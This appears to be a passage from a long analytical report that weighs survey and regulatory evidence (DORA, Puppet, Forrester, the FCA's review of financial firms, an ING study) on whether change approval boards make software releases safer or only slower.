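A researcher who didn't know which systems were fragile would see 5.2% against 5.6% and conclude that boards have a negligible effect on failures. Puppet Labs used almost those words in 2014. The example shows that the survey result would look much the same even if boards halved failures, though nothing suggests that real boards do.

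The bias could also run the other way. A cautious company might have a board, thorough tests and experienced staff, and the board would then get credit for failures that the tests prevented. The surveys don't settle which of the two is more common. But DORA itself says that companies often respond to failures by adding approvals, and warns them against it, so it can't easily ignore that pattern when interpreting the failure rates.

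In 2014, Puppet Labs reported a similar loop: good IT performance improves a company's results, and good results make its IT more stable because the company doesn't make sudden, unreasonable demands of its technical staff. A single survey can show that IT performance and company results go together, but not how much each affects the other.

Researchers could learn more by following the same organisations before and after they introduce a board. They could also study boards that were introduced for reasons unrelated to failures. Marmorstein illustrates this approach, called an instrumental variable, with an imaginary marketing campaign that spreads a programming language to some countries before others. For boards, the equivalent might be a parent company that imposes its approval process on every firm it buys, whatever the condition of the firm's software.

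### A failure rate that responds to little

Change failure rate was an awkward measure from the start, and the researchers dropped it from their performance score in 2014. Even automated testing showed no strong link with it, which suggests that the measure doesn't pick up real differences well. Finding no link between approval boards and change failure rate is therefore only weak evidence that boards don't prevent failures.

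The comparison is a little unfair, because the measure did pick up some differences. In the same survey, high-performing organisations had failure rates 50% lower than the rest. But two years later, Forsgren and Humble still listed as a surprise that the failure rate was statistically not part of IT performance. In DORA's current two-factor model, as Harvey describes it, the failure rate belongs to a separate factor called instability, along with the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs.

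The answer options made the measure even less precise. DORA's 2019 questionnaire offered six bands for the share of changes that degraded the service and needed a repair: 0–15%, 16–30%, 31–45%, 46–60%, 61–75% and 76–100%. DORA's *Survey Questions* for 2018 and 2022 list the same bands. The null results in the 2014 report and in *Accelerate* come from earlier questionnaires, which may have offered different answers.

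Suppose a board cuts an organisation's failure rate from 6% to 3%. Its customers suffer half as many failures, but its engineers give the same survey answer as before, because both rates fall in the same band. Even a fall from 14% to 1% would stay within that band. Surveying more people wouldn't help, because each answer records only the band.

Most respondents in 2019 were probably in that lowest band. The typical answer was 0–15% in three of DORA's four performance groups, which together made up 87% of the sample. A large enough survey could still detect a practice that halved failures everywhere, because some respondents would move down from the 16–30% band. DORA did find that average failure rates differed between the elite group and the two groups below it, high and medium. It found no significant difference between high and medium performers, although the high performers typically deployed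 between once a day and once a week and the medium performers between once a week and once a month.

The answer bands also affect DORA's well-known 2019 statistic that elite performers had a change failure rate seven times lower than low performers. The typical answer was 0–15% for elite performers and 46–60% for low performers. The midpoints of those bands are 7.5% and 53%, and 53 divided by 7.5 is about seven. DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2022) describes calculating such comparisons from the middle of each range. An elite team for which one change in a hundred failed therefore counted the same as one for which one in seven failed.

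The change failure rate also doesn't reflect how bad a failure is. A faulty button that an engineer fixes in two minutes counts as one failed change, and so does an error that corrupts thousands of bank accounts. Ali found in surveys that software engineers and the general public both ranked speed as the least important quality of software. The public cared most about data security, accurate data and the prevention of serious bugs. Ali exaggerates when he says that all of DORA's measures are about speed, since the change failure rate isn't, but his concern about serious bugs is valid. A board that prevented one disaster in every thousand changes, and nothing else, would lower a 5% failure rate to 4.9%. That difference would be too small for a survey of this kind to detect, but the board might still be worth having.

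### Batch size and the unchanged failure rate

Larger batches can also hide what a board catches. Suppose that 2% of changes contain a fault, independently of one another, and that a single fault makes a release fail. If a team releases changes one at a time, 2% of its releases fail, compared with 18.3% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if it releases them ten at a time. Yet the number of failed releases per 100 changes is almost the same, at two out of 100 releases in the first case and 1.8 out of ten in the second. It is slightly lower with batches because two faults sometimes land in the same release.

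To bring 18.3% back down to 2%, a board would have to catch about nine faults in ten, which is implausible. But DORA's respondents chose between bands, and that changes the answer:

| | Share of releases that fail | Failed releases per 100 changes | Faults that reach customers per 100 changes | Answer in the 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single changes, no board | 2% | 2 | 2 | 0–15% |
| Batches of ten, board catches nothing | 18.3% | 1.8 | 2 | 16–30% |
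| Batches of ten, board catches a fifth of faults | 14.9% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0–15% |
| Batches of ten, board catches half of faults | 9.6% | 1.0 | 1 | 0–15% |

At this fault rate, a board that catches one fault in five puts the team back in the lowest band. A board that catches half spares customers half the faults, yet the team still gives the same answer as a team with no board. Catching a fifth of faults is believable, especially if someone from the database team attends. This isn't evidence that boards do catch a fifth, but it means an unchanged failure rate can't prove that they catch nothing. Many readers have treated it as proof, including Warne (2019), who in *Book review* summarised the finding as boards that "don't help the stability of the system".

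The numbers depend on the assumptions. If 5% of changes were faulty, a board would need to catch about two-thirds of the faults to bring the failure rate for batches of ten into the lowest band. Respondents may also have counted differently, because DORA's question asked what percentage of "changes to production or released to users" led to trouble, which could mean individual changes or whole releases. Anyone who counted individual changes would have answered 0–15% in all four rows of the table, whatever the board did.

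The same arithmetic weakens DORA's argument that approval raises failure rates by making releases larger. If respondents counted releases, some of that increase comes from putting more changes into each one. Larger releases may also cause additional faults, because changes interact and engineers struggle to find the faulty one. Separating the two effects would require the number of faults per change, which DORA didn't ask for.

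### Findings that changed from year to year

DORA tries to repeat its findings each year, and the "Surprises" chapter of its 2022 report covers results that came out differently. The most striking one concerned trunk-based development, in which developers merge their work into one shared version of the code at least daily. DORA had found in every survey since 2014 that this improved delivery performance, but in 2022 it found the opposite. Good documentation, which had previously helped, and reliability engineering were also associated with worse delivery. Faster delivery was now associated with better results for the organisation only where the service was also reliable.

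DORA suggested several reasons. The pandemic might have changed how teams work, or small changes to the statistical model might have altered the relationships between variables. The sample had certainly changed. The share of respondents with five years' experience or less rose from 14% in 2021 to 35% in 2022, while the share with more than 16 years fell from 41% to 13%. DORA also warned that some surprises could be due to chance, because it tests many relationships. It published them anyway, because hiding awkward results would make the familiar ones look more certain than they are. The 2022 results show that a DORA finding can hold for years and then reverse when different people answer.

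The performance groups moved around as well:

| Share of respondents | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 7% (part of the high group) | 20% | 26% | no such group |
| High | 48% | 23% | 40% | 11% |
| Medium | 37% | 44% | 28% | 69% |
| Low | 15% | 12% | 7% | 19% |

DORA draws its performance groups afresh from each survey's answers, so a group's name doesn't refer to a fixed standard. The elite group can disappear from one year to the next even if the best teams perform as well as before. The best-known result on approval, that respondents with a heavyweight process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, depends on where the boundary of the low group fell in 2019. A different sample might have put the boundary elsewhere and produced a different multiple.

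In 2022 DORA also grouped respondents a second way, taking reliability into account. The largest of the four groups, "Slowing", contained 34% of respondents. These teams typically deployed between once a week and once a month, took between a week and a month to deliver a change, and had a failure rate of 0–15%. In DORA's words, they "do not deploy too often, but when they do, they are likely to succeed". In DORA's current guidance, Harvey writes that speed and stability are not a trade-off and go together for most teams. That can be true even if a third of respondents are slow and stable. A team with a competent weekly board might look like this, but DORA didn't ask about external approval that year, so nobody knows how many of these teams had a board.

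The finding on approval has been tested less often than the one on trunk-based development. The 2018 questionnaire's only question on approval was what percentage of approvals people carried out manually. The 2022 and 2023 questionnaires contain nothing on boards or senior managers, though the 2023 one includes a question on how long code review takes. The old statements on approval still appear in DORA's *Survey Questions* for its Core Model.

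DORA's methods have improved in ways that answer several of its critics. In DX's interview *The science behind DORA*, lead researcher Derek DeBellis explains that his team now tries to list possible hidden causes, such as organisation size, before writing the survey, so that it can collect the data needed to adjust for them. In 2023 the team replaced one large statistical model with several small ones, each built around one hypothesis, because adding variables to a large model can confuse the relationships in it. DeBellis also called the change failure rate "tricky" to analyse when the answers are ranges. According to DORA's *Survey Questions* for 2023, respondents could give any value from 0% to 100%.

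DeBellis's team now also estimates a range of plausible sizes for each effect and compares it with a zone around zero where an effect would be too small to matter in practice, for example between −0.2 and 0.2 on a ten-point scale. If the whole range lies inside the zone, that is good evidence that the practice makes no useful difference, but if the range is wide and merely includes zero, the team has learned very little. This comparison would have been particularly useful for boards, because the 2019 report doesn't show which case applies to the link between boards and failed changes.

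### Why the slowdown is the safer finding

Most of these weaknesses do less harm to the result on speed. The bands for lead time ran from less than an hour to more than six months, and waiting for a weekly meeting can move a team from one band to another. If the hypothetical bank's engineer could otherwise release a change within a day, the nine-day wait for the board and the weekend would move the answer up two bands, from "less than one day" to "between one week and one month". The questionnaire can detect that delay, although it can't detect a halving of failures from 6% to 3%. Respondents also know about the delay first-hand, because they have to wait themselves.

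Waiting for a board meeting delays a change, whatever else is true of the company. The surveys could still overstate the effect, because companies with fragile systems may be slow for other reasons and also more likely to have boards. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that boards slow delivery, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The surveys also don't distinguish a board that meets weekly from one that approves changes electronically within the hour, which might cause almost no delay.

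The conclusion that heavier approval has no safety benefit is much weaker. DORA looked for lower failure rates where approval was heavier and didn't find them, which counts against the claim that boards obviously make systems stable. But its measure was coarse, and the organisations it surveyed may have set up boards because their systems kept failing. DORA could easily have missed a moderate benefit, or a large one confined to rare disasters. Finding such a benefit would take counts of actual changes and failures from company records, along with the size of each release, the seriousness of each failure and the kind of approval that came before it.

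## Puppet's 2020 survey of four approaches to change management

Organisations with approval boards may also have few automated tests, so researchers who measure only approval could blame the board for faults that the missing tests let through. Puppet, which kept publishing a State of DevOps report separately from DORA, measured both approval and automation in 2020. Its survey received 2,415 responses from people in IT, software development and information security. According to Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report Finds Link* (2020), the research firm ONR hosted the survey and analysed the data, and Puppet and CircleCI wrote the report. Puppet and CircleCI both sell automation software, so they stood to gain from a result in favour of automation.

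The data are again people's descriptions of their own workplaces. But unlike DORA's results, they allow us to compare firms with both heavy approval and heavy automation, firms with only one, and firms with neither.

### What counted as approval, automation and effectiveness

Puppet and CircleCI call approval "orthodox" when a committee such as a CAB approves changes, several levels of management must agree, changes go live only in set windows, and the person who requests a change is not allowed to carry it out. This definition is broader than DORA's external approval because it includes release windows and segregation of duties.

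"Adaptive" approval relies on people close to the work. The team approves its own changes, gets approval in advance by proving that a change is safe, and reviews changes afterwards to find improvements. A firm can score high on both kinds of approval, for instance if the team approves a change and then sends it to a committee.

The automation score combined automated testing, deployment and ways of limiting damage, such as canary releases and feature flags. Feature flags let staff turn a new function on or off without another release.

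Effectiveness had three parts. "Implementation success" combined the change failure rate with deployment frequency. "Efficiency" was high if a change needed only one approval, from someone with the right skills, had a mandatory wait of less than two weeks, required little paperwork, and nobody had to back it out. "Performance sentiment" recorded whether respondents believed their process reduced risk and downtime, spread useful information, and allowed the pace of change the business needed.

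### The four groups

The analysis sorted respondents into four groups, with "high" and "low" meaning above or below the average of the groups:

| | Orthodox approval | Adaptive approval | Automation | Revenue under $100 million | Revenue over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering-driven | Low | High | High | 37% | 26% |
| Ad hoc | Low | Low | Low | 43% | 19% |
| Governance-focused | High | Low | Low | 24% | 33% |
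| Operationally mature | High | High | High | 11% | 10% |

Engineering-driven firms, mostly technology companies, wrote most of their changes as code, so they could test and review them like any other software. Ad hoc firms, many of them in technology or education, let teams approve and carry out their own changes, usually with a manual review. Governance-focused firms relied on committees and manual checks, and their staff mostly followed the rules. In this group, 40% of respondents worked for companies with more than 5,000 employees.

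Despite its name, the "operationally mature" group had the worst overall results. Its members were mostly mid-sized firms, often in energy, manufacturing or finance. They had the highest levels of automation and of both kinds of approval, and also reviewed many changes by hand.

The table below gives the share of each group with highly effective change management:

| | Little orthodox approval | Heavy orthodox approval |
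|---|---|---|
| Heavy automation | 32% (engineering-driven) | 3% (operationally mature) |
| Little automation | 20% (ad hoc) | 11% (governance-focused) |

Heavy approval goes with lower effectiveness in both rows, so a lack of automation can't be the only reason firms with boards score badly. That is the survey's main addition to DORA's finding.

The differences between the columns are harder to explain. Among firms with light approval, those with more automation did better, but among firms with heavy approval, those with more automation did worse. Automated testing seems unlikely to harm a firm just because it also has a board, so the groups probably differ in other ways. The effectiveness score also penalizes firms for having several layers of approval, whatever those layers achieve.

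### A correlation partly built into the score

In Puppet's 2020 survey, 83% of firms with highly orthodox approval had high or very high inefficiency, compared with 58% of those with a medium level of orthodox approval and 9% of those with little.

Some of that gap follows from the definitions. A firm scores high on orthodox approval if several levels of management must approve a change, and high on efficiency if a change needs only one approval, so it can't score high on both. Operationally mature firms were especially likely to lose efficiency points because they combined committee approval with approval by the team. Of that group, 93% had low or very low efficiency. In the engineering-driven group, 75% had high or very high efficiency, according to Coralogix's *How to Implement Effective DevOps Change Management*, a software vendor's article that describes several of the report's charts.

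Waiting time also counts toward the score, but the two-week limit is generous enough that the hypothetical bank's nine-day wait would pass. The bank would still lose points if both a manager and the board had to approve the new connection limit. Only one of the five efficiency criteria, whether staff had to back changes out, concerns faults. The figures of 83% and 9% are therefore good evidence that heavy approval takes time and paperwork, but poor evidence about safety.

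Implementation success is a little more informative, but half of it is deployment frequency, which a board lowers just by making people wait. Puppet and CircleCI say that operationally mature firms had a lower change success rate as well as fewer deployments, but they give no separate figure for the success rate. A large difference in that rate would be evidence against the idea that a board adds safety on top of good automation, unless those firms also ran more difficult systems.

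The report's link between DevOps and effectiveness has a similar flaw. Firms at a high level of "DevOps evolution" were nearly three times as likely as those at a low level to have highly effective change management (22% against 8%). But one of the practices that define the higher levels is letting people work without manual approval from outside the team. In Perforce's *The State of DevOps Report 2026* (2026), which continues the series, an organisation must have at least 61% deployment automation to count as highly mature. Comparing mature organisations with the rest therefore can't isolate the effect of automation.

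### Company size and system complexity

Ad hoc firms came second despite having little process and little automation. Puppet and CircleCI attribute this to the firms having few procedures to slow them down and fairly high implementation success. Taken at face value, the result would suggest that a large bank could improve by dropping both its approval board and its automated tests.

A better explanation is that small firms with simple systems need less of either. In the ad hoc group, 57% of respondents worked for firms with fewer than 1,000 employees. In Puppet's podcast *Life After the State of DevOps Report*, Michael Stahnke, one of the report's authors, says that in such a firm an engineer can lean over and tell a colleague about a deployment. The bank's fault, a connection limit that exceeds what another team's database can accept, is much less likely if the same four people run the service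 and the database.

Larger firms also have more formal approval. The share with medium or high orthodox approval rose from 23% of firms with fewer than 500 employees to 36% of those with 500 to 1,000 and 47% of larger ones. Automation was about the same across firm sizes. The chart's caption limits these figures to a subgroup that the report elsewhere calls too small to analyse, which is presumably a mistake. Efficiency and implementation success fell as headcount rose, so firm size could produce a link between boards and poor results even if boards had no effect.

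Complex systems could also lead to both delays and approval boards. Puppet and CircleCI quote Evan Bottcher, a software consultant whose colleagues studied hundreds of tasks at an Australian telecommunications company. Tasks that had to wait for another team took 10 to 12 times as long as those a single team could finish. A company whose systems depend heavily on one another would have many such delays even without a board, and it would also have more reason to set one up.

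Firms may also apply lighter rules to less important systems. On the podcast, co-author Nigel Kersten said that many companies' cloud teams move quickly because the people in charge of change management and compliance ignore them. He thought this increased risk, and expected firms to accept "a little bit of slowdown" as critical systems such as core banking moved to the cloud. Stahnke added that companies had introduced every approval in these complicated processes because something went wrong. Puppet's survey therefore has the same problem as DORA's, which is that failures may lead to approvals as well as approvals to failures.

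Company size doesn't fully explain the differences, though. More than a quarter of the engineering-driven group worked for companies with over $1 billion in revenue, compared with a tenth of the operationally mature group, yet the engineering-driven group did far better. But revenue is a crude guide to complexity, since an energy company and a software company with equal revenue may run very different systems. A comparison of firms with similar size and systems would be more convincing, but the report doesn't include one.

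### Confidence and evasion in the operationally mature group

Operationally mature firms had the most confidence in their change management. Coralogix reports that 73% of them had high or very high performance sentiment. Sentiment was low or very low at 70% of governance-focused firms and 80% of ad hoc firms. Engineering-driven firms had the best results but also rated their process poorly.

Puppet and CircleCI suggest that people who put a lot of effort and documentation into a process tend to believe it works. Engineering-driven firms may also notice failures more because they make so many changes. If a company makes 500 changes a week and 1% fail, its staff deal with one incident every working day.

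Kersten said on the podcast that most people in organisations with heavy, slow processes were happier with them. That is true of the operationally mature group but not of the governance-focused group, which had equally formal approval but little confidence. Automation doesn't fully explain the confidence either, because the engineering-driven group had plenty of automation but wasn't confident. Only firms that combined formal approval with automation were confident.

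The difference may partly reflect who answered. Stahnke suggested that people who run the process would naturally rate it highly, and Kersten replied that respondents had all sorts of roles. They did, but information security staff made up 37% of the operationally mature group and no more than 5% of any other. Security staff may also judge a process by how well it protects the company, and the group did well on one such measure. Among its members with the most advanced DevOps practices, 75% could fix a critical security vulnerability within a day, compared with 60% in the engineering-driven group and 53% in the governance-focused one.

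Respondents in this confident group also said that approvers rubber-stamped many changes and that teams regularly bypassed the procedure without consequences. The group's poor results therefore don't show what happens when a board examines each change carefully. The governance-focused group is a better test because its members seldom evaded the rules. Of that group, 62% had low or very low implementation success. But the success score includes deployment frequency, and these firms had little automation to catch what the board missed.

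The combination of confidence and evasion is a warning for a company that relies on human sign-off. Approval records look much the same whether or not anybody read the requests, so staff may trust a check that nobody carries out. Stahnke advised asking when a safeguard last worked and what it costs. For a board, that could mean counting how often it rejects or alters a change because of a real fault.

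Involving staff in how the process works may be easier than abolishing the board. Among firms with high employee involvement, 39% had highly effective change management, compared with 7% of those with low involvement. People may be more willing to take part in a process that already works well, but asking engineers which steps are useless takes little effort.

### Forrester on availability

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, asked about a different outcome, availability, which is the share of time a system is working. *The DevOps Hypothesis Is Sound* (2020) reports its late-2020 survey of 268 professionals who ran digital systems. Forrester drew them at random from a panel instead of relying on DevOps mailing lists as DORA had.

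The results in Forrester's *The New Change Management* appear to come from that survey. Effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability. Sending every change to a CAB was not correlated with availability, business results or the change failure rate.

These findings are compatible, because an organisation can manage changes well without a committee that reviews every change. It still has to coordinate teams, reduce risk and keep records for auditors. Forrester therefore rejects the claim that *Accelerate* disproved change management, since Forsgren and colleagues studied who should approve changes, not whether a process should exist.

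The correlation involving board review deserves more trust than the one involving effectiveness. Whether every change goes to a board is closer to a plain fact, while "effective" is a judgement, and people whose systems rarely fail are likely to call their process effective for that reason. The lack of a correlation with availability is also useful because availability, unlike the change failure rate, reflects how long outages last.

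With 268 respondents, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.12, on a scale from zero to one, to pass the usual statistical test, so Forrester could have missed a small benefit. It examined about 700 correlations, and roughly 30%, or 210, "bore fruit". Chance alone would produce about 35 at the one-in-twenty significance level, so most of the 210 are probably real, though any single one could be a fluke.

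Forrester's result covers the practice of sending every change to the board, so it doesn't show how well boards work when they review only dangerous changes. Forrester's opinion piece *The 3 Myths of IT Change Management Are Holding You Back* recommends this selective approach, with boards for complex changes and automation for standard ones.

### Committees at financial firms

*Compliance through Continuous Delivery* (Fenton, 2025) surveys 50 people at banks and other financial firms, and gives some idea of which part of outside approval causes the delay. Its publisher, Octopus Deploy, sells deployment software, and the report recommends that firms standardise on a deployment tool. Fenton describes the respondents' jobs and how he calculated the scores, but not how Octopus recruited the respondents. Because the 50 people were spread over several approval arrangements, some of the results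 must rest on a handful of answers.

Fenton gave each firm a delivery score out of 100 based on deployment frequency and lead time. The median was 68.8 for firms where the team, its manager and then another department approved a change, and 56.2 for firms where only the team and its manager did. Firms that used a committee drawn from several departments did badly whatever other approvals they had. In an article for Octopus, *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals*, Fleming puts their scores about 40 to 60% below those of firms with very complex approval chains but no committee.

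If that pattern is real, the delay comes more from waiting for several outsiders to meet than from asking one. More approvals still meant slower delivery overall, and the median score for one approval was three times the median for six. Fenton's score leaves out failures, so it can't show whether the committees caught any problems.

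## The UK regulator's review of a million changes at financial firms

The surveys relied on people's descriptions of their own workplaces. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, could ask firms for their records instead. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reviews changes that banks, insurers and other firms made in 2019. It gives how often changes caused incidents and the share of major changes that boards approved.

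The review followed a decade of serious IT failures in the industry. Most firms had told the FCA that their change management was mature. But they also reported nearly 1,000 material incidents in 2019, and changes caused 17% of them.

### What the FCA collected

The FCA chose 23 firms: eight wholesale firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers. It asked each for 18 figures, including the number of changes of each type and the number of incidents that resulted. It also sent questionnaires about how the firms build, test and approve changes, surveyed their directors confidentially, and held workshops. Four more firms gave the FCA their complete change and incident logs for a year.

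The FCA used these records instead of asking people to estimate a failure rate from memory or pick one from wide bands, as DORA's respondents did. Its "change success rate" combines the number of incidents per change, their severity, their average length and whether customers noticed them. A firm with a higher success rate may therefore have had just as many incidents as its peers, but shorter or milder ones.

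One weakness of company records is that an incident counts against a change only if somebody links the two. *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* (Kapel, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the difficulty in making that link to inadequate data. The FCA also had to drop one of the five firms from its pilot on changes from 2018 because the firm's data were so poor.

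### How often changes caused incidents

| | Changes in 2019 | Resulting incidents | Incidents per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | about 860,000 (implied) | 13,767 | 1.6 |
| Major changes | nearly 68,000 | 2,600 | 3.8 |
| Emergency changes | over 33,000 | about 500 (implied) | 1.5 |

The FCA says it analysed over a million changes, but 13,767 incidents at a rate of 1.6% would mean only about 860,000. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since a rate of 1.55% would still give fewer than 890,000. The FCA also reports an average of 35,000 changes per firm, or about 805,000 for 23 firms. In describing its methods, it mentions nearly 20,000 incidents, not 13,767.

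The larger totals probably include the four firms that supplied full logs, while the rates cover only the main sample. The FCA reports that 14% of the 13,767 incidents, or about 1,930, affected customers, and that each firm had 80 of these on average. That average fits the 23 firms in the main sample (84 each) better than all 27 firms (71 each). But this explanation may be incomplete, because the four extra firms would then have had some 6,000 incidents from perhaps 140,000 changes, a rate of more than 4%. Dividing all 20,000 incidents by a million changes gives an overall rate of 2%, so incidents were rare either way.

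Major changes are those that a firm considers high-risk or high-impact, and they usually need approval from management and a CAB. They accounted for 8% of changes and 19% of incidents, which made them about 2.7 times as likely as other changes to cause an incident. The FCA describes them as twice as likely, but this understates the difference because the overall incident rate of 1.6% includes major changes. Without them, the rate is about 1.4%.

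The FCA points out that major changes failed more often "despite the increased oversight". Firms choose these changes for extra review because they expect trouble, so the higher failure rate is a poor argument against oversight. People at the workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up. Some larger firms said changes required by new regulations were especially hard to split because they had fixed deadlines. The 3.8% rate suggests that firms can recognise risky changes to some extent, but it doesn't show how many would have failed without a board.

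The incident rate for emergency changes could be misleading in the opposite direction. These changes caused incidents slightly less often than the average change, despite their lighter review. The FCA suggests that staff may not open a new incident ticket if the problem they are trying to fix already has one. Engineers may also take more care in an emergency. Use of the category also varies a lot between firms, some of which classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies.

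Changes caused 7.4% of all incidents that customers noticed, but 24% of those that firms rated as high severity. The FCA doesn't split the severe incidents by type of change, so its figures don't show how many followed a board's approval.

### Established governance and frequent releases

The FCA grouped the firms by performance and looked for traits that the better ones shared. One was older governance, meaning older arrangements for overseeing and approving changes. Firms that had kept the same arrangements for more than a year had fewer incidents per change than firms with newer ones. Most firms had introduced theirs between six months and a year earlier.

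The FCA concludes that "robust governance" can reduce incidents, but it measured how old firms' governance arrangements were, and an old procedure can be weak. Firms that had bad outages in 2018 may also have rewritten their rules afterwards, which would make new governance a sign of earlier trouble. Still, staff plausibly make fewer mistakes under rules they know well. DORA's 2019 survey similarly linked a clear change process to better delivery.

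Two other findings support some form of oversight. Firms that managed risk as part of daily project work did better than those that reviewed it only occasionally. Firms with fewer incidents from failed changes drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to work out what a change might affect. At the hypothetical bank, this would mean asking the database team about the new connection limit.

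The FCA found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates than firms with long release cycles, a result that DORA's supporters can cite. Most firms in the sample changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter. Of the firms that released at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated their deployment process, and 89% used microservices, which are small programs that a firm can update separately.

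The firms that released frequently also had less outdated "legacy" technology, which was itself associated with more failed changes. FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech* reports that only 8% of the firms, or about two, had none. There are too few firms to separate the effect of frequent releases from the effect of newer systems.

Firms that described more of their software development as DevOps had a slightly higher change failure rate, but the FCA said the sample was too small to draw a definite conclusion. Its findings on governance and release frequency come from the same firms, so the same caution should apply to them. The FCA also described peer review, DORA's preferred alternative to boards, as prone to human error, but it didn't compare peer review with boards.

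### The boards that almost never refused

The FCA's most quoted finding is that CABs approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. FinTech Futures gives the figure as 93%. At some firms, the board rejected no changes in 2019.

The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". It suggested that many boards may act more like "flight control", which would mean they coordinate changes without checking whether each one is sound. Workshop participants recommended choosing board members carefully and having subject experts examine changes from both a technical and a business perspective.

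Others drew stronger conclusions. The law firm Osborne Clarke wrote in *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) that the FCA had found boards tended towards "rubber-stamping", a term the FCA didn't use. Johnston (2021) called the boards "risk theatre" in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, written for Kosli, which sells software that automates the checks and records firms need for compliance.

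These critics may be right about many boards. But an approval rate is poor evidence for their view. Suppose that a board reviews 1,000 major changes and rejects 100, and that 3.8% of the other 900 fail, which is about 34. The board's value depends on what would have happened to the 100 changes that never went live:

| Rejected changes that would have failed | Failure rate without the board | Failure rate with the board | Sound changes blocked |
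|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (the board rejects at random) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 96 |
| 20% | 5.4% | 3.8% | 80 |
| 50% | 8.4% | 3.8% | 50 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 3.8% | 0 |

In the last row, the board has cut the failure rate by almost three-quarters. In the first row, it has only held up 96 sound changes and, by luck, about four bad ones. The approval rate is 90% in every row, and everything else the FCA could observe about the board's decisions is also the same.

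A good board would also approve most changes if most were sound. If boards approved 93% of major changes and 3.8% of those failed, the approved failures made up about 3.5% of all proposals (0.93 × 3.8%). If none of the rejected changes would have failed, that 3.5% is the total share of faulty proposals. If all of them would have failed, the total is about 10.5% (3.5% + 7%). A board that rejected all the faulty changes and no others would therefore have approved between about 89.5% and 96.5% of proposals. The actual rate of 93% is in the middle of that range.

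The firms' boards that rejected nothing can't have stopped any bad change by refusing it, so any benefit they had must have come from something else. More generally, the rejection rate limits how many failures a board can prevent by refusing changes. A board that rejects 1% of changes can prevent at most ten failures per 1,000 proposals this way.

*The Selective Labels Problem* describes this in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant will return only if the judge releases that person. Any record of human approvals, including a log of how often engineers approve an AI agent's requests, also lacks outcomes for whatever was refused.

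### Benefits without a refusal

A board can improve changes before it sees them. Suppose that 8% of a firm's major changes would fail if nobody outside the team reviewed them. Engineers who expect awkward questions about testing might fix half of those changes before submitting them. The board would then approve every change, and 4% would fail. A firm with more careful engineers and a board that never reads the submissions could have the same approval and failure rates.

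Knowing that a board will review their changes could also make engineers less careful, if they expect it to catch their mistakes. The FCA's figures don't show which effect is stronger. Review probably deters carelessness only if the board sometimes asks hard questions, since engineers would soon notice if nobody read the tickets.

Boards can also prevent failures by coordinating changes. Two teams might schedule sound changes to connected systems for the same Saturday night, and the board could move one to Sunday. The record would show two approvals and no rejections, though the board may have prevented an outage. The FCA's glossary lists scheduling and prioritising changes among a CAB's tasks, and DORA recommends that boards focus on coordination.

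Coordination seems especially useful at the firms in this review. When the FCA asked what made a project risky, firms in every sector most consistently named dependence on other projects. "Flight control" may therefore be valuable, even though the FCA treats it as a sign of weak assurance. The danger is that a firm believes its board is checking changes for faults when it is only scheduling them. Directors in the review were generally confident that they could assess the risks of major changes and approve them, so some may have made this mistake.

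A board may also ask for a better rollback plan before approving a change. The firm's record-keeping determines whether this counts as a rejection. If the firm logs only final decisions, its board could send back half of all proposals for improvement and still have a 100% approval rate. Rejections can be just as ambiguous, because a board may turn down a request over an empty field on the form.

### What approvers at one bank had to go on

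A board can reject the right changes only if it can recognise them. In *Learning from Change*, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tested a risk score meant to help with this at ING, a Dutch bank with more than 15,000 engineers. ING's ticket system scores each planned change from 0 to 100, using rules about matters such as the complexity of the deployment and the history of incidents. Approvers use the score to judge whether a change is ready.

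The researchers linked 175,000 changes from November 2022 to October 2023 to the bank's incident tickets. About 2.4% of the changes caused an incident in the top two of five priority levels. This rate isn't comparable with the FCA's 1.6%, because the FCA counted minor incidents too.

The score was almost useless. In the last two months of data, only 4% of the changes it rated high-risk caused a serious incident. When one harmful and one harmless change were picked at random, the harmful one had the higher score only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A board that relied on this score alone would be close to the first row of the table, where rejections are random.

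Machine-learning models trained on the bank's earlier tickets did better, and the best of them ranked such pairs correctly 71% of the time. Kapel and colleagues preferred another model, which reached 67%, because it scored 0.91 on weighted recall. The ranking figures are the better guide, because weighted recall counts harmful and harmless changes roughly in proportion to their numbers, so a model that never flagged anything would also score about 0.9.

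Even the most precise model was right about only 5% of the changes it flagged. A board that rejected all of them would block 19 harmless changes for every harmful one. It makes more sense to give flagged changes extra tests or a better rollback plan, which is also what the researchers intend. Boards that do this will approve nearly every change and still do some good.

The ING results may make the old score look worse than it was. The study covers only changes that went live, because ING cancels those that its approvers reject. If approvers had already stopped the worst of the high-scoring changes, or made engineers prepare them more carefully, the remaining ones would be safer than their scores implied. Approvers also had information besides the score. The written description of a change was the most useful input to the researchers' preferred model, so a person who reads the ticket may learn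 something that the score misses.

### Data that would show what a board achieves

Firms could learn a lot about their approval boards from records they may already keep. For each rejection, they would need the reason, what the engineer altered afterwards, and whether the change worked when it went live. If most rejected changes come back with the same code and more paperwork, the board isn't finding faults. Firms should also record changes that the board approved only after asking for an alteration, and conflicts that it resolved by moving a date.

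A firm could run rejected changes in a realistic test copy of its systems to find out whether they would have failed. It could also measure how well the board detects faults by mixing deliberately faulty change requests with genuine ones and counting how many the board catches. A faulty request might, for example, set a connection limit higher than the database accepts. The firm would have to make sure that none of the faulty changes could go live.

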